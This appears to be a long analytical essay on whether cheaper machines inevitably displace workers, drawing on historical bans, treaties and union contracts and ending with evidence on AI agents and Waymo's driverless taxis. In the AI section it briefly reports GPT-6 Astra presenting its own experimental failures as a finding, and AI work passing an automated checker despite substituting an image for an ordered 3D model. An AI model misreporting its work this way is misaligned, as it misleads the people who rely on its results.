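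New Jersey's ban on self-service fuel is still in force, and a first offence carries a fine of $50 to $250. Senator Jon Bramnick's bill to allow self-service, the *Motorist Fueling Choice and Convenience Act* (New Jersey Senate, 2026), went to a committee on 13 January and has no recorded action since. Deminski (2026) reported in *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason* that the ban was still keeping out Buc-ee's, a Texan chain of huge service stations, in July. The Knee Center expects the ban to survive for the foreseeable future.

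### Two pilots in every airliner

In the mid-twentieth century, long-distance airliners often carried two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Better radios, navigation systems and engine controls removed the last three jobs one by one. Removing the flight engineer was the most contested change. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of airliners, and later designs left the engineer out.

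Airliners still fly with at least two pilots, as American and European rules require. Manufacturers and some airlines have been interested in a smaller step than removing the second pilot, called extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies the cruise while the other sleeps. A long flight that now needs three pilots could then fly with two. If a pilot costs $250 an hour (an invented figure), leaving one off a 12-hour flight saves $3,000, or $10 for each of 300 passengers.

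Researchers commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could show that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, has nobody to catch mistakes, and can get help only by waking a colleague, who may be groggy for several minutes. EASA decided to concentrate instead on how new cockpit technology could make two-pilot flights safer.

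In September 2026 the FAA withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the change affects about 1,250 aircraft. The agency cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). Two industry groups want to see the data behind the decision (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). Although the case doesn't involve airliners, it shows that rules on crew size can get stricter as well as looser.

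Pilots have an obvious interest in keeping the two-pilot rule, and cabin crew, engineers and other aviation workers support their campaign, according to *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, from the ITF, an international federation of transport unions. But EASA asked whether the smaller crew would be as safe, so a better cockpit could change the answer, whereas New Jersey would go on forbidding self-service however safe the pump became. A safety rule will probably give way once the machine is shown to be safe enough, as happened with flight engineers, though that may be far harder to show when the person being replaced is the last backup.

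### A union contract that bans automation

American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts protected their jobs through a union contract rather than a law. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024, with automation as one of the main issues. In February 2025, nearly 99 percent of its voting members approved a six-year contract that runs until 30 September 2030. The contract forbids fully automated terminals and any equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may bring in partly automated machines if they follow agreed rules on jobs.

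The contract covers container ports from Maine to Texas, so a terminal in Savannah can't take business from one in Charleston by installing cranes that run without operators. This weakens the competitive pressure that is supposed to force employers to automate. Importers can still send some of their cargo through Canada or the Pacific coast, where the dockworkers' union agreed to allow automation in 2008. But moving a container across the continent by rail is expensive, so most cargo bound for New York will keep arriving at the port there.

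It is less certain that the contract holds back a cheaper machine. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, yet most of the world's terminals still aren't automated. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated terminals cost 15 to 35 percent less to operate than ordinary ones but were 7 to 15 percent less productive. They also cost a great deal to build. American employers may not have given up much by agreeing not to build them.

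The ban may also protect less work than it seems to. In Norfolk, Virginia, stacking cranes already make most of each movement by themselves, and a remote operator takes over to set a container down on a truck. These cranes count as partly automated because a person is still involved. If one operator can look after several cranes, machines will have taken over most of the work and displaced workers, even though the operator's job still exists and the terminal is following the contract.

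### Landmines and the fear of invasion

An anti-personnel mine is one of the oldest and simplest autonomous weapons. Once a soldier has buried it, it protects a stretch of ground for years at no further cost, exploding when anyone steps on it. The cheapest mines cost only a few dollars. Soldiers guarding the same ground cost far more, but they can tell an enemy from a farmer.

The Ottawa Convention, which took effect in 1999, bans anti-personnel mines because they explode whether a soldier or a civilian sets them off, and they go on killing civilians long after a war ends. It covers mines that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off. Mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after seeing who is there remain legal, so the ban applies only to the automatic version of the weapon. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

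No country left the treaty for 26 years. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and laid enormous numbers of mines there, which led Russia's neighbours to reconsider. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, and all five countries were out by 20 February 2026. Ukraine can't legally withdraw during a war, so it told the other members in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't provide for.

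All six countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, so the pattern fits Dafoe's account closely. A ban that is easy to keep in peacetime becomes harder to keep when a dangerous neighbour hasn't accepted it. Norway, the exception, also borders Russia but decided to stay in the treaty, so the threat did not make withdrawal automatic. Its border is short and mostly in the Arctic, so it may have less use for mines, or its government may care more about the ban.

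The treaty's members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and most countries that joined still belong to it. But like the chemical weapons treaties, it was least effective at restraining the countries that most wanted the weapon.

### Which bans last

The table compares the four prohibitions on features that seem to help a ban last.

| Prohibition | Can others see a violation? | Cost of obeying | Threat from rivals who don't obey | Record so far |
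|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service petrol in New Jersey | Immediately | About $29 a driver a year | Almost none | In force since 1949 |
| Airliners with one pilot | Easily, since regulators license crews and aircraft | Small for each passenger | Little, because major markets have similar rules | Still in force; Europe declined to relax it in 2025 |
| Fully automated ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts | Easily, since terminals are large and the union works in them | Disputed, perhaps small | Some, from other coasts and countries | Contract runs to 2030 |
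| Anti-personnel mines | Often only after use | Small in peace, possibly large in war | Severe next to Russia | Five withdrawals since 2025 |

The clearest difference between the four cases is the threat from rivals. The mine ban is the only one that exposes those who obey it to attack by somebody who doesn't, and it is the one now losing members. New Jersey bans self-service petrol, but its stations don't compete with self-service stations in Ohio. Even near the state line the ban does little harm, because petrol is cheaper in New Jersey than in New York or Pennsylvania for other reasons, and drivers cross over to buy it.

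Having a tolerable substitute for the machine matters almost as much. Attendants fill the tank perfectly well, and two pilots fly the aircraft safely. But support for a ban can disappear quickly when there aren't enough workers. Oregon's rural station owners turned against the ban on self-service when they couldn't hire anyone. The same could happen in any trade that bans machines and runs short of workers, so forecasters could watch vacancies and wages.

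A rule binds only the honest unless violations are visible. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly kept developing them, as Heninger acknowledges in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. A small laboratory is much easier to hide than a crane the height of a tall building.

Bans are also easier to enforce when few people could break them. Heninger argues that stopping an invention takes less effort than stopping its spread, because advanced research happens in a handful of places, while almost anyone can copy a finished design. He gives the example of nuclear power, where American regulation seems to have slowed research around the world. Banning a machine that is already on sale is harder because the ban has to prevent copying. New Jersey can enforce its ban on self-service petrol because petrol stations stand in fixed places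 beside public roads and need a licence to operate. It would have far more trouble banning a computer program that people could use at home.

Heninger finds that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. New Jersey's ban on self-service has lasted 77 years, but people tend to remember the long-lasting bans, and the 21 forgotten state bans on self-service help correct for that bias. Four cases are also too few to show which features matter most, especially since the features tend to occur together. Still, the cases count against Barnett and colleagues' view that a ban can only delay a technology. Even if New Jersey's ban eventually ends, it has already lasted longer than most careers. An attendant who started work there in 1949 could have retired long ago without ever competing with a self-service pump.

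### Does "unless banned" leave anything to test?

The inevitability claim becomes impossible to refute, but useless for forecasting, if its defenders count every obstacle here as a ban. They could say that scientists effectively banned geoengineering, ethics boards banned most challenge trials, and the dockworkers banned automatic cranes. The claim would then be that a cheaper machine always replaces people unless something stops it, which would be just as true if something stopped nine machines out of ten.

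The claim is testable only if its defenders define a ban before they look at the outcome. A reasonable definition is a legal rule that forbids the option outright, however well it performs. New Jersey's law and the Ottawa Convention clearly meet this definition. Because the claim makes an exception for bans, neither counts against it.

Safety rules are harder to classify. The two-pilot rule is legally binding, so in the short run it works like a ban. But if a smaller crew would pass a fair safety test, the rule should eventually change, and if it would fail, the machine's results were not acceptable to begin with. A regulator who asks for proof can look the same for years as one who would refuse any proof, but only the first publishes a standard that an applicant could meet. The FAA's proposed noise limit for supersonic aircraft is such a standard, unlike the speed limit it would replace.

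Norms should not count as bans. If disapproval alone keeps people from using a cheaper, legal machine, the claim is wrong about that machine, and the claim's defenders should admit it. Geoengineering has met with disapproval, but it is not an example because no single actor had enough to gain from using it. Disapproval can count toward a machine's full cost when it loses a company customers, but only if the company expects a real loss that someone could estimate in advance.

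Contracts make the greatest difference to the result. The usual form of the claim makes an exception for governments, but no government told the ports of New York or Savannah to keep people on their cranes. Under the looser wording of the sixth condition, which includes any binding rule, the dockworkers' contract also counts as an exception. Under the usual form, the contract could refute "always and soon", provided that full automation would be cheaper there even after the employers had paid for new terminals. Because the employers know those costs best, what they are willing to pay for the right to automate when the contract comes up for renewal in 2030 will be the best available estimate of what the ban has been costing them.

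## What historical counterexamples can and cannot prove

The dockworkers' contract could refute the claim that cheaper machines always replace people, since a single strict counterexample is enough to make that claim false. It would hardly affect the claim that cheaper machines usually replace people, because one exception barely changes how often something happens. The same is true of most cases.

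Suppose cheaper machines displace people in 90 percent of eligible cases. The chance that ten such cases include at least one exception is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

A historian who finds one exception among ten cases has therefore found about what a believer in "usually" would expect.

Historians can rarely be certain that a case is a strict counterexample, because few old companies left accounts good enough to calculate full cost. But "always" is so strong that even doubtful cases threaten it. If there are five candidates, each with only a 20 percent chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. (This assumes that the doubts about each case are independent. They may not be, if historians underestimate the cost of machines everywhere.)

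### How the cases compare

| Case | Cheaper at full cost? | Legal? | Did the decider gain? | Enough time? | Replaced people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone exchanges | In big cities from about 1917, in small towns later | Yes | Yes, though AT&T had few rivals | Yes | Yes, slowly |
| Tractors | On some farms in the 1920s, on most later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, indirectly |
| Automatic lifts | In quiet buildings by the 1920s, in busy ones from about 1950 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
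| Dishwashers | Slightly, if loading is no bother | Yes | Slightly | Yes | In most homes that have one |
| AI at drive-throughs | Not in the early tests | Yes | Not at first | No | Partly, and spreading |
| AI at Klarna | Probably, for simple questions | Yes | Yes, for those questions | No | Partly |
| Voice bot at Commonwealth Bank | Not for 45 of the jobs | Yes | Not from cutting those jobs | No | Not in those jobs |
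| Self-service petrol in New Jersey | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Airliners with one pilot | Unknown until somebody shows they are safe | No | Probably | No | No |
| Automated ports, Atlantic and Gulf coasts | Disputed | Yes, but a union contract forbids them | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Anti-personnel mines | Only if civilian deaths don't count | Not for treaty members | Armies did | Yes | Unclear |
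| Supersonic airliners | No | Yes, over oceans | No | Yes | No, they had pilots too |
| Nuclear-powered bombers | No | Yes | No | Never finished | No, they had crews too |
| Poison gas against protected troops | Probably not | Restricted by treaty | Doubtful | Yes | No, it competed with explosives |
| Poison gas in the Pacific war | Possibly | Yes, for the United States | Possibly | No | No, it competed with other weapons |
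| Geoengineering | For the world as a whole | Yes, mostly | Hardly | Not yet | No workers at stake |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Yes, for existing reactors | No, after the phase-out | Partly | Yes | No workers at stake |
| Vaccine challenge trials | For the public | Yes, if an ethics board agrees | Hardly | Not during the pandemic | No workers at stake |

A strict counterexample needs a yes for cost, legality and time, and a no in the last column. Whether the decider gained often explains why people were not replaced, but it is not part of the test.

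No case in the table is a certain counterexample. The telephone exchange comes closest to refuting "always and soon". Twenty years after AT&T's engineers recommended dial service, 44 sizeable cities still didn't have it. If dial was cheaper throughout that time in even one of them, that city is a strict counterexample, and it would be surprising if there were none. Ports are another candidate, since most of the world's container terminals still aren't automated and many of them have no contract like the American dockworkers'. But the published costs don't show whether full automation would have saved those terminals money.

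Neither case refutes "always in the end". Machines did eventually take over the switchboards, and they may yet take over the ports.

Several of the other cases refute a broader idea, that people will build whatever they can build. America cancelled the Boeing 2707 although Concorde and the Tupolev Tu-144 proved that supersonic airliners could fly. Nobody has deployed geoengineering, though spraying particles from aircraft is probably within reach. The nuclear-powered bomber is weaker evidence, because engineers may never have been able to make a useful one. Concorde and poison gas were made, so they count only against the idea that every finished technology comes into general use. None of these cases counts against the narrower claim that employers switch to cheaper machines, because in none of them did an employer turn down a saving on wages.

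### Technologies that nobody remembers

Most of the cases in the table are famous, and famous cases may not be typical. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has tried to collect a wider set, and reported about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed proper study. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), mentions a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

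Maas thinks even a long list of counterexamples may be incomplete. Some projects left no public record. Others were forgotten so completely that nobody now thinks of them as having been possible, and people wrongly assume that still others could never have worked. People also remember new weapons better than cancelled ones.

His later essay *No True Scotland* gives an example from architecture. In the second century, builders near modern Peshawar put up wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall, far higher than almost anything in Rome. Lightning eventually burned them down and left almost nothing, whereas plenty of Roman stone survives. Scholars have added another bias by studying the rise of technologies more than their fall, according to *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies meant to correct this.

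One of Maas's cases matters more here than the bombs, because the machine would have replaced paid workers. He says that for centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England because of a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. The mills were legal and there was plenty of time to adopt them, but the cost comparison is missing. If an economic historian could show that a sawmill would have undercut English hand sawyers throughout that period, the case would be a strict counterexample to "always and soon". A defender might reasonably reply that a ban people believe in has the same effect as a real one, but the claim makes an exception only for actual bans.

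### Did people hold back, or did the machine not work?

The usual objection to lists like this is that many of the technologies weren't good enough. Maas's essay attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to taste. In the 1900s, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars, but buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. In a comment on the essay, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel finds this very hard to believe. He points out that the energy a battery can store for its weight or size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, and asks whether anyone can put a comparable number on the effect of masculinity.

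The objection is good, but the two explanations can reinforce each other. If fewer people buy electric cars, companies have less reason to improve batteries, much as a shortage of new reactors made it harder to learn how to build them cheaply. British dairies, which had no reason to care about image, ran electric milk floats for decades on short rounds where a weak battery was good enough. That suggests range was the main problem for everyone else.

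If scruples or regulations held a technology back, somebody without them should have gone ahead. The Soviet airline had no American rules to obey and still gave up its supersonic aircraft, which suggests that cost was the reason. Maas accepts that in some of his cases the people in charge thought the technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. But he warns against assuming this every time, because it is easy to claim in hindsight that a government would have raced ahead if it had seen any chance of success.

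People have similar arguments about technological stagnation in general. Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* contrasts writers such as the investor Peter Thiel, who blame regulation and fear of risk, with the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who emphasises physical limits. A list of stalled technologies can't settle that dispute, because both sides can explain why those technologies stalled.

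### Twenty cases out of how many?

Even a complete and accurate list of cases of restraint would not show how common restraint is. Suppose researchers confirm that people turned down 20 technologies they had a strong incentive to use. That would be half of all such technologies if there were 40, but only 1 percent if there were 2,000.

Nobody knows how many technological temptations people have faced in total. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing for examples of resistance. That is a sensible way to learn why people resist a technology, but it can't show how often they do, because nobody was looking for the times they gave in. The project lists three investigated cases and a dozen or so others that might qualify, from airships to genetically modified crops. Histories of invention have the opposite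 gap. A timeline of major innovations, like the one behind Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, records what people built but not what they turned down.

The total also depends on what counts as eligible. Counting every patented idea gives millions, nearly all of which failed because nobody wanted them. There may be only a few dozen if a technology must have been worth billions to a particular company or government.

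A better method is to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. The count of states that dropped their bans on self-service petrol comes close to this, as does Bessen's check on the occupations in the 1950 census. Both count outcomes against a complete set of cases, but neither measures how often cheaper machines displace people. For example, an occupation can remain in the census long after machines have taken over most of its work.

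A researcher could list every labour-saving machine advertised in a trade catalogue from around 1925, work out which were cheaper than workers once all costs were counted, and check which had taken over the work by 1950. This would be slow and tedious, but it would improve forecasts more than another hundred examples of people choosing not to use a cheaper machine.

### Estimating a rate from a few cases

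Suppose somebody did this and found ten eligible cases. In nine of them the machine displaced people, and in one it didn't. The obvious estimate of the failure rate is one in ten, but ten cases is a small sample. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this situation. If every possible rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after f failures in n cases the chance that the next case fails is

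(f + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a claim will fail in the next case by adding one to the number of failures and two to the number of cases. One failure in ten cases gives 2/12, or about 17 percent, while ten failures in 100 cases give 11/102, or about 11 percent. The added numbers pull the estimate toward one half, but they matter less as cases accumulate.

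The 17 percent figure is only the middle of a wide range. Under the same assumptions, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between about 3 and 36 percent.

In a set this small, a single disputed case can also change the estimate a lot. If a critic shows that the dockworkers' contract counts as a ban, the one failure drops out, leaving no failures in nine cases, and the estimate falls by nearly half, to 1/11, or 9 percent. If instead one of the nine successes turns out to be a failure, the estimate rises to 3/12, or 25 percent.

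Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance of an exception never reaches zero. After 1,000 displacements in a row, it is still 1 in 1,002. Counting past cases can therefore make exceptions look very unlikely, but it cannot establish that cheaper machines always replace people. That claim needs an argument for why exceptions can't happen, such as the one from competition.

The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones and that the cases are independent. Five countries left the landmine treaty within months of each other because of the same war, so counting them as five independent failures would exaggerate the evidence. And if the ten cases are the ten most famous, the answer may be badly wrong even though the arithmetic is exact.

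### What would count against the claim?

Barnett and colleagues allow exceptions for delays and for technologies that have good substitutes or whose benefits arrive slowly. It is hard to think of an unused technology that fits none of these. Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues judge how useful a technology is by whether people adopted it, so they would conclude that any technology people didn't adopt lacked a decisive advantage.

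Defenders can reasonably answer that an exception does no harm if people can check it independently of the result. "An object falls unless something holds it up" is still a meaningful claim, because we can see a shelf without first checking whether the vase fell. The exception for substitutes meets this test because anyone can compare prices and performance before a technology succeeds or fails. The exception for slow benefits meets it if somebody estimates in advance how long the benefits will take, and the exception for delays meets it only if it comes with a date.

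*The Myth of Technological Inevitability* reports that WIRED regularly argued between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was the future and that people should get used to it. If the American government wouldn't pay for the research, the magazine argued, a private laboratory or China would do it. More than twenty years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Barnett and colleagues reasonably explain this by the slow benefits of cloning. But they offered that explanation after the forecast had failed, so the failure can't also serve as evidence for the explanation. The explanation would be better supported if it correctly predicted which of today's technologies will stall for the same reason.

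A prediction with a date still can't be tested if nobody says what to measure. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recalls that the historian Henry Adams expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. It's not clear what anyone could have measured that year to check whether he was right.

Barnett and colleagues propose a real test, which is whether humanity can give up technologies with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities". Their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Yet Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Defenders can reply that many of those states had an ally's weapons to protect them or had signed a treaty, and that the claim concerns humanity as a whole, which still has nuclear weapons.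 But a claim about displacement has to hold for most users, and most of the states that considered building a bomb ended up without one.

Another way to protect the claim is to say that the counterexamples come from the wrong kind of society. A determinist might dismiss the wheeled toys of ancient Mexico because the people who made them never approached an industrial revolution. *No True Scotland* examines several definitions of a truly technological civilisation, including ones based on its monuments, its ability to survive and its contribution to industrialisation, and finds none of them defensible. Maas would consider evidence from every society and weigh each case. That seems right for the broad question of whether technology follows a fixed course. For the narrower question of whether employers buy cheaper machines, Heilbroner's point about market economies is a principled reason to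 give ancient cases less weight, because he based it on how markets work rather than on which cases fit.

The claim can be tested once its defenders fix its terms in advance. RethinkX comes closest to doing this, with its rule that disruption always follows a tenfold cut in cost. Applied to full cost, the rule would fail if a machine did a job for a tenth of what people cost, stayed legal in a large market for 20 years, and still did less than half the work. No machine in the table had so large an advantage for so long without displacing people. This supports the guarded version of the claim only modestly, because few machines in the table were ever ten times cheaper at full cost.

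### Disputes about AI are often disputes about history

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, compared writers who expect AI to transform society with those who doubt it. They conclude that the two sides often agree about what current systems can do but disagree about how technology has changed in the past. They trace the dispute to three questions: whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent, over what period it makes sense to predict technology, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down. They think science can't prove an answer to any of these.

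Their best example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks technological progress as a whole is exponential, while Modis thinks the same history is the middle of an S-curve that will level off. The two men can't settle this by looking up the facts, because much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis.

It is hard to predict where an S-curve will level off. In 2005 Modis fitted one to the growth of internet use and expected a ceiling of about 72 percent of people. Fisher and Severini report that the American figure is now around 92 percent and still rising. Modis offered his forecast only as an illustration, but anyone who predicts where automation will stop faces the same difficulty.

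Surveys of experts also have this problem. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of when human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 percent of those invited answered the more recent survey, and that about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who thought the question was silly probably didn't reply. A list of cases of restraint has the same weakness when researchers have asked people for examples.

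For jobs, Fisher and Severini's first question matters less than the other two. A restaurant manager needs to know whether an ordering system gets the orders right, not whether it is truly intelligent. Fisher and Severini also seem too pessimistic about what evidence can settle. There may be no final answer to whether technology accelerates over the centuries, but counting can show whether machines take most drive-through orders by 2036.

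They are more persuasive about the effects of believing in inevitability. A company that is sure its rivals will build advanced AI has a strong reason to build it first, and its rivals can reason the same way. They argue that if such AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. When a forecast helps bring about the result it predicts, its success is weak evidence for the theory of history behind it.

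## How autonomous AI compares with the historical cases

Most uses of autonomous AI are only a year or two old, so nobody can yet measure its diffusion lag. But by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check AI against the six conditions for displacement, from a real cost advantage to the absence of a prohibition. Driverless taxis deserve the closest look because a California regulator publishes their miles, rides and collisions.

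### Is AI cheaper than a person for a whole job?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI, calculates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, this is a faster fall than for any earlier transformative technology. But the strongest models are still expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the best models from the AI company Anthropic, already costs more than it is worth for many tasks.

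Few researchers have measured what it costs to produce the finished work a client wants. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. Human judges pass an AI's work only if it is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the test came out, judges passed the best AI agent's work on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, they passed Claude Fable 5's work on 15.8 percent.

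The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, or $600 each. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project and the other models $50, so the AI looks four to twelve times cheaper than the freelancer. But a client who tries the AI first still has to hire the freelancer whenever the AI fails. Trying the AI first saves money only when

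q × h > a + c

where q is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, h the freelancer's price, a the cost of the AI and c the cost of checking its work.

| Model | Projects passed (q) | Average saving on freelancers (q × $600) | AI budget (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

Even if checking were free, a client who spent the full budget would lose $55 a project with Fable 5 and roughly break even with Opus 4.8. The budgets are upper limits, so the real costs are somewhat lower. A client who could tell in advance which projects suited the AI would pay at most $150 for work worth $600.

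The falling price of AI could change this result quickly. Suppose checking costs $60 a project and the AI costs $150. The client then needs a success rate of 35 percent to break even. If the AI's price falls 13-fold, to about $12, the client needs only 12 percent, which Fable 5 already exceeds. Checking would then make up more than four-fifths of the client's spending on each attempt.

Clients cannot yet rely on another AI to check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human judges. The automated judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. One of those projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator rather than from the 3D model the client had ordered. A checker would have to open the 3D file to notice.

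Epoch AI has also tested AI models on work its own employees do. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to respond that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures in its write-up as a finding about the models.

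In November Epoch tested newer models, and Hong (2026) reports the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A score of 82 percent doesn't mean that AI could do 82 percent of Epoch's work, because somebody still has to find and fix the faults in each piece, which can take nearly as long as doing it from scratch. AI therefore saves little time until a model is good enough to need no checking, and then it saves a lot. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models improve.

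On this evidence, the first condition holds for some tasks but few whole jobs. The tests may underestimate AI, because a company that uses it every day learns which work to give it. But they also leave out liability and switching costs, which would make AI look worse.

### Who is handing work to AI?

For Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, the polling company Ipsos asked American workers whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes to at least one of ten tasks. The most common were analysing data (7.1 percent), reading work documents (5.7 percent) and maintaining records (5.3 percent).

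This is replacement at the level of tasks rather than displacement as defined here, because a contractor who loses one kind of assignment may keep the rest. But it suggests that the second condition, a gain to whoever decides, is easiest to meet when a manager can stop paying a contractor and keep the fee in the team's budget. An employee who automates their own job, by contrast, may only be making themselves redundant.

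Contractors are probably also the easiest people to replace without reorganising anything. They already receive written instructions and send back finished work, so a client can give the same instructions to a machine. Replacing an employee is harder when colleagues depend on them for things nobody wrote down.

Use of AI is spreading much faster than displacement of workers. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel sees nothing unusual in how people are adopting AI, and calls the process boring in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026).

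Work is shifting to machines much faster inside AI companies than it did in the historical cases. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Claude took part in more than 90 percent of the research but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

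Anthropic meets the conditions for displacement unusually well. Its engineers know the machine better than anyone, can often test its work by running the code, and benefit directly when it works. Changing how a team operates doesn't require persuading a hospital board or retraining a call centre. The company also screens every action its agents take. In one month it screened more than a billion actions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Few ordinary businesses could build such a system themselves.

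Anthropic's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast AI can spread under good conditions than of how fast it will spread elsewhere. Anthropic also produced the figures itself, and it has reasons to want its product to look capable. An October 2026 Epoch AI article on whether AI can automate AI research is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Dimauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that it had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, funded partly by $5 billion of borrowed money. According to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, the service operated in 15 American metropolitan areas and was preparing to enter a dozen more, as well as ten other countries.

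The fleet is concentrated in a few places, much as automatic telephone exchanges once were. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates from September of more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Those three areas had roughly two-thirds of the total, while Houston had about 50 vehicles.

California's Public Utilities Commission collects the most detailed data. The table uses figures from *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The rides, miles and collision rate for April to June are calculated from the percentage changes Hubbard gives.

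| Waymo in California, 2026 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Miles driven per ride | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Remote help per 1,000 miles | 4.9 times | 4.9 times |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 |

The machine does nearly all the driving. Staff in a control room helped a car 161,824 times from July to September, about once every 206 miles. Assuming each intervention took five minutes and the cars averaged 16 miles an hour, people provided about one hour of remote help for every 150 hours of driving. At $30 an hour, that help would cost a little over 1 cent a mile. Even if the staff spent three-quarters of their time waiting for a call, it would cost only about 5 cents a mile.

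A human driver who earns $24 an hour at the same speed costs $1.50 a mile. Waymo can therefore spend almost that much extra per mile on sensors, computers, cleaning and depots before the human becomes cheaper. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's cost per mile, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's extra spending is below that limit.

Empty driving makes the target harder to reach. Suppose a car costs 60 cents a mile to run without counting the driver, and a human driver covers 6.7 miles for each ride. The ride then costs

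6.7 × ($1.50 + $0.60) ≈ $14.07

If a driverless car covers 8.2 miles for a ride that takes a human driver 6.7, it can cost only about $1.12 extra per mile before the ride becomes more expensive than the human's. If it also covered 6.7 miles, the limit would be $1.50. Hubbard suggests that Waymo's fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas. If so, the empty miles should fall as ridership grows.

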